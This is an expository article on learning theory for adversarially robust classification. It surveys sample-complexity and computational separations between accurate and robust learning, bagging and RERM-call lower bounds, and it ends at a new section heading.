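# When learning a robust classifier is exponentially harder than learning an accurate one

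## Standard learning, robust learning and the five ways robustness can fail

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers first encountered such attacks in spam filtering and malware detection, and from 2013 onwards found them in neural networks that label images and recognize speech. A classifier is adversarially robust if it gives the right label to an input and to every small alteration of it.

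Computational learning theory studies how many examples and how much computing time learning requires. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the dimension of the input, which is the number of coordinates that describe it. For some tasks, an efficient algorithm can find an accurate classifier, but finding a robust one takes exponential time, or at least more than any polynomial. A robust classifier does exist for these tasks, and a modest number of examples would be enough to identify it, so the difficulty is the computing time needed to find it.

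### Accurate and robust classifiers

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define a classification task as a family of pairs of probability distributions $(D_0, D_1)$. Inputs with label 0 come from $D_0$, inputs with label 1 come from $D_1$, and the two labels are equally common. The designer of a learning algorithm knows the family but not which pair the algorithm will face. The algorithm receives random examples from both distributions in that pair and must output a classifier $f$, a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. If the family contained only one pair, there would be nothing to learn, because the algorithm could ignore the examples and output a good classifier that its designer had built in.

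The standard error of $f$ is the probability that it is wrong on a fresh, unaltered input:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D_0}[f(x)\neq 0]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D_1}[f(x)\neq 1].$$

For the robust error, let $U(x)$ be the perturbation set of $x$, the set of altered versions that an adversary may substitute for $x$ at test time. Usually it is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. For images a common choice lets every pixel value move by at most $\varepsilon$. The robust error is the probability that a fresh input has at least one altered version on which $f$ is wrong:

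$$\mathrm{err}_U(f)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D_0}[\exists z\in U(x): f(z)\neq 0]+\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D_1}[\exists z\in U(x): f(z)\neq 1].$$

If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the robust error equals the standard error. If $U(x)$ also contains other points, the robust error is at least as large as the standard error and may be far larger, because a single misclassified point in $U(x)$ counts as a failure. Random noise might almost never hit that point, but an adversary would search for it.

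A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose every input is either −1, with label 0, or +1, with label 1, both equally likely, and the adversary may move an input by up to 0.3. A threshold classifier answers 1 at or above its threshold and 0 below it. With the threshold at 0, it labels both inputs correctly, and the adversary can't change this, since it can move −1 only as far as −0.7 and +1 only as far as 0.7. With the threshold at 0.9, the standard error is still zero, but the adversary can move +1 to 0.8, where the classifier answers 0. Half of all inputs are therefore vulnerable, and the robust error is 1/2. A classifier that always gives the same answer has the same robust error, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues remarked in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). A classifier that is right at exactly −1 and +1 and wrong everywhere else does even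 worse under attack, with standard error 0 and robust error 1.

All the training examples in this task lie at −1 or +1, so a learner that only counts mistakes on them cannot distinguish a threshold at 0 from one at 0.9. It must also check the perturbed versions of each example. On a line, this requires checking only two endpoints, but in thousands of dimensions the perturbation set is vast. If the perturbation radius is 1, the adversary can move both −1 and +1 to 0. Whichever label a classifier gives to 0 is then wrong for one of them, so no classifier has robust error below 1/2.

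An alternative definition compares $f(z)$ with the true label of $z$ rather than the label of the original $x$, so the classifier must be correct throughout the ball. This requirement may be too strong, according to *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). "Robust" can also mean resistant to corrupted training data, which is a different problem. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026), for example, an adversary replaces a fraction of the training set before learning starts.

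### Many examples or much time

The usual framework for studying how hard learning is is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 and Servedio (2025) surveys in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner receives random inputs labeled by an unknown rule from a known class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a classifier whose standard error is at most $\alpha$, whatever the input distribution and the true rule. (Textbooks write $\varepsilon$ for $\alpha$; here $\varepsilon$ is the radius of a perturbation.) Bubeck and colleagues point out that this is their setting with the radius set to zero. The family then consists of all pairs $(D_0, D_1)$ for which some rule in the class gives label 0 to everything from $D_0$ and label 1 to everything from $D_1$.

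PAC learning counts examples and running time separately. The number of examples a learner needs, whatever the computing time, is its sample complexity, and it is often surprisingly small. Suppose the class contains $N$ rules and the learner finds one that makes no mistakes on $m$ random examples. A rule with true error above $\alpha$ survives $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m\le e^{-\alpha m}$, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most $Ne^{-\alpha m}$. That chance is no more than $\delta$ as soon as

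$$m\;\ge\;\frac1\alpha\left(\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The number of examples needed depends on $N$ only through its logarithm. For instance, conjunctions over $n$ yes-or-no features are rules such as "red and metal and not round". Each feature can appear plain, negated or not at all, so there are $3^n$ such rules. With $n=100$ and $\alpha=\delta=0.01$, about 11,400 examples are enough to choose among some $5\times10^{47}$ rules. Trying the rules one by one would take far too long, but a polynomial-time algorithm can find one that fits the data. It starts with the conjunction of all features and all their negations, then removes every item that some positive example contradicts.

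Richer classes have no such shortcut. For the class of all rules that polynomial-size Boolean circuits can compute, a polynomial number of examples is still enough by the same formula, but the general method for finding a rule that fits them is exhaustive search. Similarly, in robust learning, the data may determine a good rule that no fast algorithm can find.

For an infinite class such as the thresholds on a line, $\ln N$ is infinite, so the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces it. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a rule that produces each possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have $d=1$ because they can give a single point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Up to constant factors, $d$ determines how many examples PAC learning needs,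 but not its running time. When some rule in the class is perfect, PAC learning needs about $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\alpha$ examples.

Running time can depend on the form in which the learner must give its answer. A proper learner must output a member of the class it competes with, while an improper learner may output any classifier. Servedio illustrates this with the class of rules that join three conjunctions with "or". A fast proper learner for this class could also be used to decide quickly whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, a problem for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. An improper learner can avoid this obstacle because the distributive law turns each rule into an "and" of clauses, each clause an "or" of at most three features or negated features. There are at most $(2n)^3$ such clauses. If the learner treats each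 clause as a new feature and runs the striking-out method, it succeeds in polynomial time, with an "and" of clauses as its output instead of an "or" of three conjunctions.

In robust learning, the distinction between proper and improper learners affects even the number of examples needed. Some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be robustly learned by any proper learner, however many examples it receives, whereas improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) takes the result about proper learners as its starting point.

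### What an exponential separation claims

A separation is a proof that some task takes little of a named resource to learn in the standard sense but much more to learn robustly. When the resource is time and the gap is exponential, the proof has two parts. The first is an algorithm that finds an accurate classifier in polynomial time for every pair of distributions in the family. The second is a lower bound showing that no algorithm of a stated kind can find a robust classifier for every pair without an exponential amount of work. At $n=100$, the polynomial $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

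The lower bound concerns the worst task in the family. Every fast algorithm fails on some task, but different algorithms may fail on different tasks. No single task is hard in itself, since a program with the right classifier written in would solve it at once. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this form, in which any polynomial-time learner has robust accuracy close to chance "on some task in the family". *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) proves something stronger by drawing the task at random, so that a fast learner fails on a typical task in the family and not only on the worst one. That family was still built for the proof, and neither result implies anything about photographs or speech without a further argument that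 those tasks resemble the constructed ones.

We say "of a stated kind" because nobody can yet prove such lower bounds for all algorithms. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve. Servedio explains that finding a rule that fits the examples would then be quick for any reasonable class, and so would PAC learning. An unconditional proof of hardness would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, which is a major open problem. Bubeck and colleagues describe two usual alternatives. The first is to assume that some well-studied problem is hard and show that a fast learner would solve it. The second is to prove hardness outright for a restricted kind of algorithm. Their first paper took the second approach, with statistical query algorithms, which use averages over the data and never inspect individual examples. The later constructions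 rest on cryptographic assumptions.

### Five worlds

Why do the classifiers that people actually train have adversarial examples? In May 2018 Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations. Their follow-up paper that November added one they had missed, and Degwekar and colleagues arranged the five as "worlds":

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but every one is too slow to compute.
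3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too many examples.
4. An efficient robust classifier exists and few examples suffice, but training takes too much time.
5. Efficient robust classifiers exist and efficient training is possible, and we may just not have found the right algorithm.

The scheme follows Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 list of possible worlds in complexity theory, according to *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). But here each task has its own world, which can change with the adversary's radius, as it did for the thresholds when the radius grew from 0.3 to 1. Degwekar and colleagues warn that the boundaries between worlds are coarse, because "efficient" means only that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, and success means a large constant accuracy such as 99%.

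The case for World 1 comes from the geometry of high dimensions. In a Gaussian distribution with $n$ coordinates, a typical point lies at distance about $\sqrt n$ from the centre, yet for any region that holds half the probability, nearly all other points lie within a constant distance of it. Fawzi and colleagues argued in 2018 that if a smooth function turned Gaussian vectors into images, a relatively tiny change to the vector would therefore carry most images across the boundary of any classifier. However, people seem to recognize images robustly, which suggests that a function that fits real images would have to be far from smooth, and the bound would then be weak. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people, too, often misclassify adversarially altered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard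 collection of small photographs in ten categories. Human vision may not be perfectly robust at the perturbation sizes used in that benchmark.

World 2 was the missing case, in which a robust classifier might be fully known but useless because evaluating it on one input takes too long. Ordinary PAC learning excludes such classifiers by convention, because a learner counts as fast only if the classifier it outputs is also fast to evaluate. Degwekar and colleagues constructed World 2 tasks for which accurate classification is trivial.

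The standard example of World 3 comes from Schmidt and colleagues. The two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds centred at opposite points. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% standard error, but any algorithm needs about $\sqrt n$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to learn one that is robust to a small constant shift of every coordinate. This gap is polynomial, and Bubeck and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to $n$ always suffices for a family of this size. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the distribution-free setting robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning. This is compatible with the Gaussian example because a PAC learner must handle the worst distribution, on which standard learning already needs many examples. The Gaussian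 clouds are unusually easy for standard learning, so robustness can require more examples there.

The exponential separations belong to World 4, where the obstacle is computation time. As far as Bubeck and colleagues knew, nobody had connected adversarial examples with the computational limits of learning algorithms before 2018. Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural tasks belong to World 4 and guess that they belong to World 5. They showed that a World 4 task would yield cryptographic tools, and they would be surprised if image classification did that.

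A task with two concentric spheres illustrates World 5. The classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on, where one sphere has radius 1, the other has a different radius, and both are high-dimensional. Gilmer and colleagues found that accurate neural networks had adversarial examples near most points. The networks were at fault, because measuring a point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly with very little computation. Progress on image benchmarks also partly fits World 5. In 2018 the best defence on CIFAR-10 correctly classified fewer than half of the altered pictures. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison that covers robust models published up to 2024, the most robust model correctly classifies 75.28% of pictures when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, and 93.6% of unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on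 unaltered pictures. So the methods of 2018 had not reached whatever limit there is, but the remaining shortfall is compatible with any of the five worlds.

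## How many examples and how many optimizer calls robustness costs

Bubeck and colleagues showed that if a family of tasks is finite and every task in it has a robust classifier, a moderate number of examples is enough to find one. This was an early reason to doubt that a shortage of examples explained why trained classifiers were not robust, an explanation that looked plausible in 2018.

### Finite families

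Let $F$ be a finite list of classifiers. Suppose that for every pair of distributions in the family, some classifier in $F$ has robust error at most $\beta$ on each of the two labels. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor,

$$m\;=\;\frac{\beta+\alpha}{\alpha^2}\,\ln|F|$$

examples of each label are then enough to find a classifier with robust error at most $\beta+\alpha$. Their learner is a robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), a procedure that returns the member of a class with the fewest robust mistakes on the training set. If $\beta=0$, the formula becomes $\ln|F|/\alpha$, which is the count for standard learning from a finite class.

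The proof uses a union bound. We call a classifier bad if its robust error on some label exceeds $\beta+\alpha$. By chance, a bad classifier might have an observed error rate of only $\beta+\alpha/2$ on the training set. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, shows that the probability of this is at most $e^{-m\alpha^2/(8(\beta+\alpha))}$. There are at most $|F|$ bad classifiers, so the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $|F|$ times as large, and it becomes small once $m$ is a suitable multiple of the formula above. A similar estimate shows that the observed rate of the good classifier probably stays below $\beta+\alpha/2$. If both hold, RERM returns a classifier whose observed rate is below $\beta+\alpha/2$, so the classifier is not bad.

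The formula does not depend on the size of the perturbation set. However large that set is, a classifier is either robustly right or robustly wrong on a given example, so its robust error is an average of yes-or-no outcomes, just like its standard error. The formula also does not measure computing time. A RERM may have to compare all $|F|$ classifiers, and for each one it must search the perturbation set of every training example.

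For infinite families, Bubeck and colleagues replace $|F|$ with a covering number, the number of pairs of distributions needed so that every pair in the family is close to one of them. Two distributions are close if moving a small part of the probability anywhere and the rest a short distance turns one into the other. The first kind of move adds a little to the error, and the second uses up a little of the perturbation radius. This extends the result to inputs that a neural network with bounded weights can approximately generate from Gaussian noise.

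### Two Gaussian clouds

Even if a moderate number of examples is enough for robustness, accuracy alone may need far fewer, as in the two-cloud task of Schmidt and colleagues. The labels are −1 and +1, and an input with label $y$ is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of the $n$ coordinates. The centre $\theta$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt n$, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. The noise may be as large as $\sigma=c\,n^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so in high dimensions it can far exceed the signal in any single coordinate.

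From one example $(x,y)$, the learner forms the vector $w=yx$ and classifies a fresh input $x'$ by the sign of the inner product $w\cdot x'$. If $x'$ has label +1, the contributions of many weak coordinates add up to about $\lVert\theta\rVert^2=n$, plus noise whose largest part has size about $\sigma^2\sqrt n=c^2n$. For small $c$, the noise rarely changes the sign, and the standard error is at most 1%.

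An adversary who may shift every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can exploit the same addition by shifting each one against the sign of $w$ there. This lowers the product by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $w$. These coordinates are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the product falls by about $\varepsilon\sigma n$, which exceeds $n$ when $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sigma$, or order $n^{-1/4}$. Averaging $yx$ over $m$ examples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt m$, so the attack stops working when $m$ is about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n$.

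No other algorithm does much better. Suppose $\theta$ is drawn from a standard Gaussian. After $m$ examples, the learner's posterior distribution for $\theta$ is a Gaussian centred at some estimate $\bar z$. If every coordinate of $\bar z$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size, the adversary can subtract $\bar z$ from inputs with label +1 and add it to inputs with label −1. Given the examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. A typical coordinate of $\bar z$ has size about $\sqrt m/\sigma$, and the largest of the $n$ coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times as large. The attack therefore works until $m$ reaches the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt n/\ln n$.

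Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with adversarial training, which approximates RERM in practice by training a network on perturbed versions of its examples. On CIFAR-10, the network learned to classify all its training pictures correctly even under attack, but it was right on only 47% of attacked test pictures. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the robust accuracy on test pictures was about 90%, close to the accuracy on training pictures.

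They explain the difference with a second task, in which every coordinate is −1 or +1 and agrees with a hidden pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers still need far more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a layer that thresholds them greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

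The extra examples need not have labels. If the adversary may also leave $x$ as it is, then

$$\mathrm{err}_U(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(f)+\Pr[f\text{ changes its answer somewhere in }U(x)],$$

and the last term does not involve the label. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use a decomposition of this kind to show that, with enough unlabelled inputs, robust learning can need almost as few labels as standard learning. Unlabelled data also improved adversarial training in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For photographs, where labelling is often the expensive part, this makes the gap in examples less of an obstacle than it first appeared.

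### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Unlike the Gaussian task, which fixes the shape of the distributions, PAC learning allows any distribution. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that a finite VC dimension $d$ is also enough for robust PAC learning, but only if the learner may be improper.

The counterexample for proper learners starts with $3m$ inputs whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Each classifier labels every point 1 except for $m$ isolated points, its flaws, which it labels 0. Each of its flaws lies in a different ball, and never at the centre. The class has one classifier for every choice of $m$ balls, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

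The VC dimension of this class is at most 1. To shatter two points, the class would need one classifier that gives 0 to both and another that gives 0 to only one of them. But if a classifier gives 0 to both, both are its private flaws, so every other classifier gives them 1. The class is as simple as possible by the usual measure, but its robust mistakes are much more varied. A classifier is robustly wrong at exactly the inputs whose balls contain its flaws, and those inputs can be any $m$ of the $3m$.

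Now let the distribution use only $2m$ of the $3m$ inputs, all equally likely and all with label 1. The classifier whose flaws lie in the $m$ unused balls is perfectly robust. A learner with $m$ examples has seen at most half of the inputs in use. If it is proper, it must output a classifier with $m$ flaws. It can keep them away from the inputs it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the remaining inputs are in use. When the $m$ examples are all different, half of the $2m$ unseen inputs are in use, so about $m/2$ of the flaws fall on inputs in use, giving an average robust error of 1/4. Repeated examples raise this average. Montasser and colleagues deduce that for some choice of the $2m$ inputs, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

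The class constructed so far depends on $m$, and a larger sample would be enough for a proper learner. The proof therefore combines one such construction for every $m$ into a single class, making each classifier wrong on all the inputs of the other constructions. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

An improper learner can easily handle these distributions by answering 1 everywhere. It could also take a majority vote of three different classifiers from the right construction. No two of them are wrong at the same point, so at least two of the three are correct at every point in every ball.

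Proper learning fails completely only when perturbation sets can be of unbounded size. If $U(x)$ never has more than $k$ members, a single call to RERM works with about $d\ln k/\alpha$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, according to a bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour that Montasser cites. Digital pictures have perturbation sets of bounded size. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, then $k=17^{3072}$ and $\ln k$ is about 8,700. This factor is large but finite, and the construction with the private flaws implies that some proper learners need a factor of order $\ln k$.

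### The first general bound

The improper learner of 2019 also works by voting, but it needs many examples. Its analysis involves the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of labels occurs at some point. Thresholds on a line have $d^*=1$ because, for any two thresholds, no point gets label 0 from the left one and label 1 from the right one.

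Montasser and colleagues train a RERM on each small subset of about $d$ examples. They then use boosting, which repeatedly shifts weight to the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong, to build a majority vote that is right on every perturbation of every training example. Finally, they keep only a random selection of about $d^*$ voters. The vote proportions in this selection are close to those of the full vote at all points simultaneously, so the majority stays right.

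The resulting classifier depends on only $k\approx d\cdot d^*$ training examples, because each of the $d^*$ voters depends on $d$ of them. There are at most $m^k$ ways to choose $k$ examples out of $m$. A union bound over these choices shows that if such a classifier is robustly right on the whole training set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its robust error is at most

$$\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

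The number of examples needed is therefore of order $d\cdot d^*/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$, so this bound is exponential in $d$. For $d=10$ the product $d\cdot d^*$ can be 20,470, while the corresponding factor for standard learning is 10. The algorithm also calls RERM about $m^d$ times, or $10^{30}$ times for $d=10$ and a thousand examples. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a bound linear in $d$ was possible and suggested bagging as a more practical method.

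### Voting over random subsamples

Bagging trains the same procedure on many random subsamples of the data and lets the resulting classifiers vote. In August 2026 Montasser proved that bagged RERMs need only

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}\right)$$

examples in the realizable case, where some classifier in the class has robust error zero. In September Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof of the same bound. It matches what standard learning needs, up to a constant factor. For $d=10$, the 20,470 in the old bound becomes 10.

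The two algorithms draw their subsamples differently. Montasser's samples with replacement from a random initial stretch of the data, while Hanneke and Shaeiri's keeps each example with probability 1/2. Voting helps in both because the adversary has to fool at least half of the classifiers with the same altered input, whereas it could tailor the perturbation to the flaws of a single RERM.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof starts with $m$ examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust mistake. For each subset $A$ of these examples, RERM returns a classifier $h_A$ that is robustly right on every example in $A$. Each example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is then put to a vote of the classifiers $h_A$ from all $2^{m-1}$ subsets that do not contain $i$. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which its vote is robustly wrong. The claim is that $q\le 60d$, however large $m$ is.

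For each of these $q$ examples, fix one altered input $z_i\in U(x_i)$ on which the vote is wrong. Since the vote is wrong at $z_i$, at least half of the $2^{m-1}$ voters are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all $2^m$ subsets. An average subset is therefore wrong on at least $q/4$ of the fixed points. If a fraction $g$ of the subsets are wrong on at least $q/5$ of them, then

$$\frac q4\;\le\;g\,q+(1-g)\frac q5,$$

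and so $g\ge 1/16$. At least one subset in sixteen leads to a classifier that is wrong on a fifth or more of the fixed points.

The next step counts patterns. Each classifier $h_A$ is right on some of the $q$ fixed points and wrong on the others. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of right and wrong on $q\geq d$ points, by a standard result called Sauer's lemma. So among the subsets with many errors, at least

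$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/d)^d}$$

must share a single pattern, which contains $r\ge q/5$ errors.

But few subsets can share it. If $A$ contains example $i$, then $h_A$ is right on every altered version of $x_i$, including $z_i$. A subset that produces the pattern must therefore leave out all $r$ of the examples on which the pattern has an error. Only $2^{m-r}$ subsets do so, and this is at most $2^{m-q/5}$. Together the two counts give

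$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d.$$

For fixed $d$, the left side grows exponentially in $q$, while the right side grows only polynomially. With $d=1$ and $q=60$, for example, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality is false. It fails for every $d\ge1$ once $q$ reaches $60d$, which proves the claim.

The proof depends on fixing the points $z_i$. The robust mistakes of a class can form arbitrarily complicated patterns even when $d=1$, as the classifiers with private flaws showed. Once the proof has fixed one altered input per example, only the ordinary mistakes of the class on $q$ points matter, and the VC dimension limits the patterns these can form. This step would fail for a single RERM, because each subset's classifier might be wrong at a different altered input.

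By symmetry, a fresh example is as likely to fool the vote as any of the $m$ examples that the proof leaves out in turn, so the expected robust error is at most $60d/m$. For $d=10$, 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one vote on each initial stretch of the data, from a quarter of it to nearly all of it, and take the majority of those votes.

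In the agnostic case, the class may contain no perfectly robust classifier, and the learner aims for a robust error within $\alpha$ of the best one in the class. A RERM can then be wrong on its own training examples, so the counting argument no longer works. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the examples that a subset keeps with those it leaves out. On the kept examples, the RERM makes no more robust mistakes than the best classifier for the full sample. The kept examples are chosen at random, so the errors at the fixed points on the two halves differ by only about $\sqrt{dm}$ in expectation. Their learner also uses held-out data to set the share of votes needed for label 1, instead of fixing it at one half. It needs $O((d+\ln(1/\delta))/\alpha^2)$ examples, again the same as in standard learning. Montasser's agnostic bound is weaker by logarithmic factors.

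These results are consistent with those for the Gaussian task, which is far from the worst case for standard learning. Halfspaces in $n=10{,}000$ dimensions have VC dimension 10,001, so on the worst realizable distribution, 99% accuracy takes on the order of a million examples even without an adversary. The Gaussian task takes one example without an adversary and, ignoring constants and the factor $\varepsilon^2$, on the order of $\sqrt n=100$ with an adversary, which is still far below the worst case. Photographs may well resemble the Gaussian clouds in this respect, so the new theorems don't rule out the suggestion that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust learning.

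Depending on the adversary, robust learning can even need fewer examples than standard learning. Montasser and colleagues give an extreme case where the class contains every possible classifier and the adversary may replace any input by any other. Standard learning is then impossible on an infinite input space, but robust learning only has to compete with the two classifiers that always give the same answer. In the realizable case, one example is enough to tell which of them is right. The number of examples also depends on how robustness is defined. If a classifier had to match the true label of the altered input, some simple classes would need exponentially many examples.

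### How many calls to the optimizer

The exact vote over all subsets would take $2^m$ calls to RERM. A random selection of voters is enough, for the same reason as in the 2019 algorithm. Montasser's version makes $O(d^*+\ln(1/\delta))$ calls. These calls do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, whereas boosting proceeds in rounds. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote over several adversarially trained networks would reduce overfitting in practice.

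Since $d^*$ can be exponential in $d$, the number of calls can still be exponential in $d$. In standard learning, three calls are enough. The learner splits its data into three equal parts, runs an ordinary optimizer on each to find a classifier that makes no mistakes on that part, and takes the majority vote. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that the expected error of this vote is optimal up to a constant factor, which a single call cannot guarantee. They conjectured that the vote is also optimal with high probability, and Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved this in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three classifiers are wrong, and classifiers trained on separate data rarely make the same mistake. The constant in their proof is $10^7$, so the theorem is about rates of growth, not practical sample sizes.

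Montasser proved that nothing similar holds for robust learning. For every $d$ and every number of examples $m$, there are classes with VC dimension $d$ and dual VC dimension $d^*=2^{d+1}-1$ that no learner can reliably learn with at most $d^*-1$ calls to RERM. For any such learner, there is a realizable task on which its robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

The construction uses classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_K$, one of which is the target. Let $B=2^d-1$, so that $d^*=2B+1$. For each label $b$ and each set $J$ of at most $B$ classifiers, there is a point at which the classifiers in $J$ output $1-b$ and all the others output $b$. Each example is generated by drawing a label $b$ and a large random set $A$ of classifiers that never includes the target. The adversary may then use any point with this $b$ whose set $J$ lies inside $A$. Every classifier in $A$ is robustly wrong on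 the example, because the adversary can choose the point at which only that classifier errs. The target is always right, but $K is so large that many other classifiers are also robustly right on all $m$ training examples, and the data do not distinguish the target from them. A few thousand optimizer calls will almost certainly fail to find the target.

The learner can still combine the classifiers it has received in any way it likes. The case $d=1$, where $B=1$ and $d^*=3$, shows why two of them are too few. Suppose RERM has returned $f_4$ and $f_9$. Consider the point with $b=1$ at which only $f_4$ is wrong, and the point with $b=0$ at which only $f_9$ is wrong:

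| Point | Answer of $f_4$ | Answer of $f_9$ | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=1$, $J=\{4\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b=0$, $J=\{9\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two classifiers give the same pair of answers at both points, but the correct labels differ. With a third classifier, say $f_{12}$, a majority vote would get both points right. For general $d$, a learner with at most $2B$ classifiers faces the same ambiguity, because we can split them into two sets of at most $B$ and find two such points. At most $B$ classifiers are wrong at any point, so a majority vote among $2B+1$ different ones is always right.

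If the learner could read $b$ off the point itself, it would not need the classifiers. To prevent this, Montasser makes many copies of the set of points and shuffles each copy independently. A fresh input almost always comes from a copy that did not occur in the training data, so the learner must rely on the returned classifiers alone. RERM's choice of classifiers could reveal something about the shuffling, but $d^*-1$ answers reveal too little to help with more than a small share of the copies. On some task, the learner's expected robust error is therefore above 0.49, hardly better than guessing.

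For a class with $d=10$ and $d^*=2047$, the results compare as follows. The example counts are for the realizable case and leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$.

| Learning problem | Examples | Calls to the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, vote of three | $10/\alpha$ | 3 |
| Robust, 2019 algorithm | $20{,}470/\alpha$ | about $m^{10}$ |
| Robust, bagging (2026) | $10/\alpha$ | on the order of 2,047; for some classes 2,046 are too few |

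The exponential gap is now in the number of calls rather than the number of examples. The lower bound on calls applies in the oracle model, where the learner knows the class only through RERM's answers. A learner that knew how the points were shuffled could answer $b$ everywhere and would need no calls. The original inputs in the construction also lie outside their own perturbation sets, and every classifier in the class has standard error 1/2 on them. The theorem therefore compares general guarantees for robust and standard learning, and does not provide a single task that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly.

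The hard class behind "however many examples" changes with $m$. For $d=10$ and $m=100$, the construction has about $10^{637}$ classifiers. By the finite-class count, about 7,300 examples and a single call would be enough to learn that class to robust error at most 1/5 with probability at least 2/3. A learner with 7,300 examples fails on a different, much larger class.

The gap is exponential in $d$ but not in the size of the input. The definition of $d^*$ requires $d^*$ classifiers that give every combination of answers, which takes at least $2^{d^*}$ different points. Inputs of $n$ bits allow only $2^n$ points, so $d^*$ is at most $n$. A class with $d^*=2047$ therefore needs inputs of at least 2,047 bits, and in the construction with $m=100$, specifying a point takes more than two million bits, so 2,047 calls are few relative to the input length. For many natural classes, $d^*$ is also small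 relative to $d$. Montasser notes that it equals $d$ for halfspaces and is polynomial in $d$ for neural networks with threshold units.

By the upper bound, if RERM runs in polynomial time for a class, and $d$ and $d^*$ are polynomial in the input dimension, then bagging learns the class robustly in polynomial time in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the learner must also be able to check quickly whether a classifier is robust on a given example. Some classes, including halfspaces, have a fast RERM in the realizable case. Conversely, if a class with small $d$ and $d^*$ has no efficient robust learner in the realizable case, then it must be hard to find even one classifier that is robustly correct on a modest training set, which is what each RERM call does.

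## Robustness as agreement with the true concept

The robust error used so far makes sense when small alterations to the input never change its true label. When they do, some correct answers count as mistakes. Comparing the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered input avoids this, but makes some very simple classes impossible to learn.

### Two definitions of robust error

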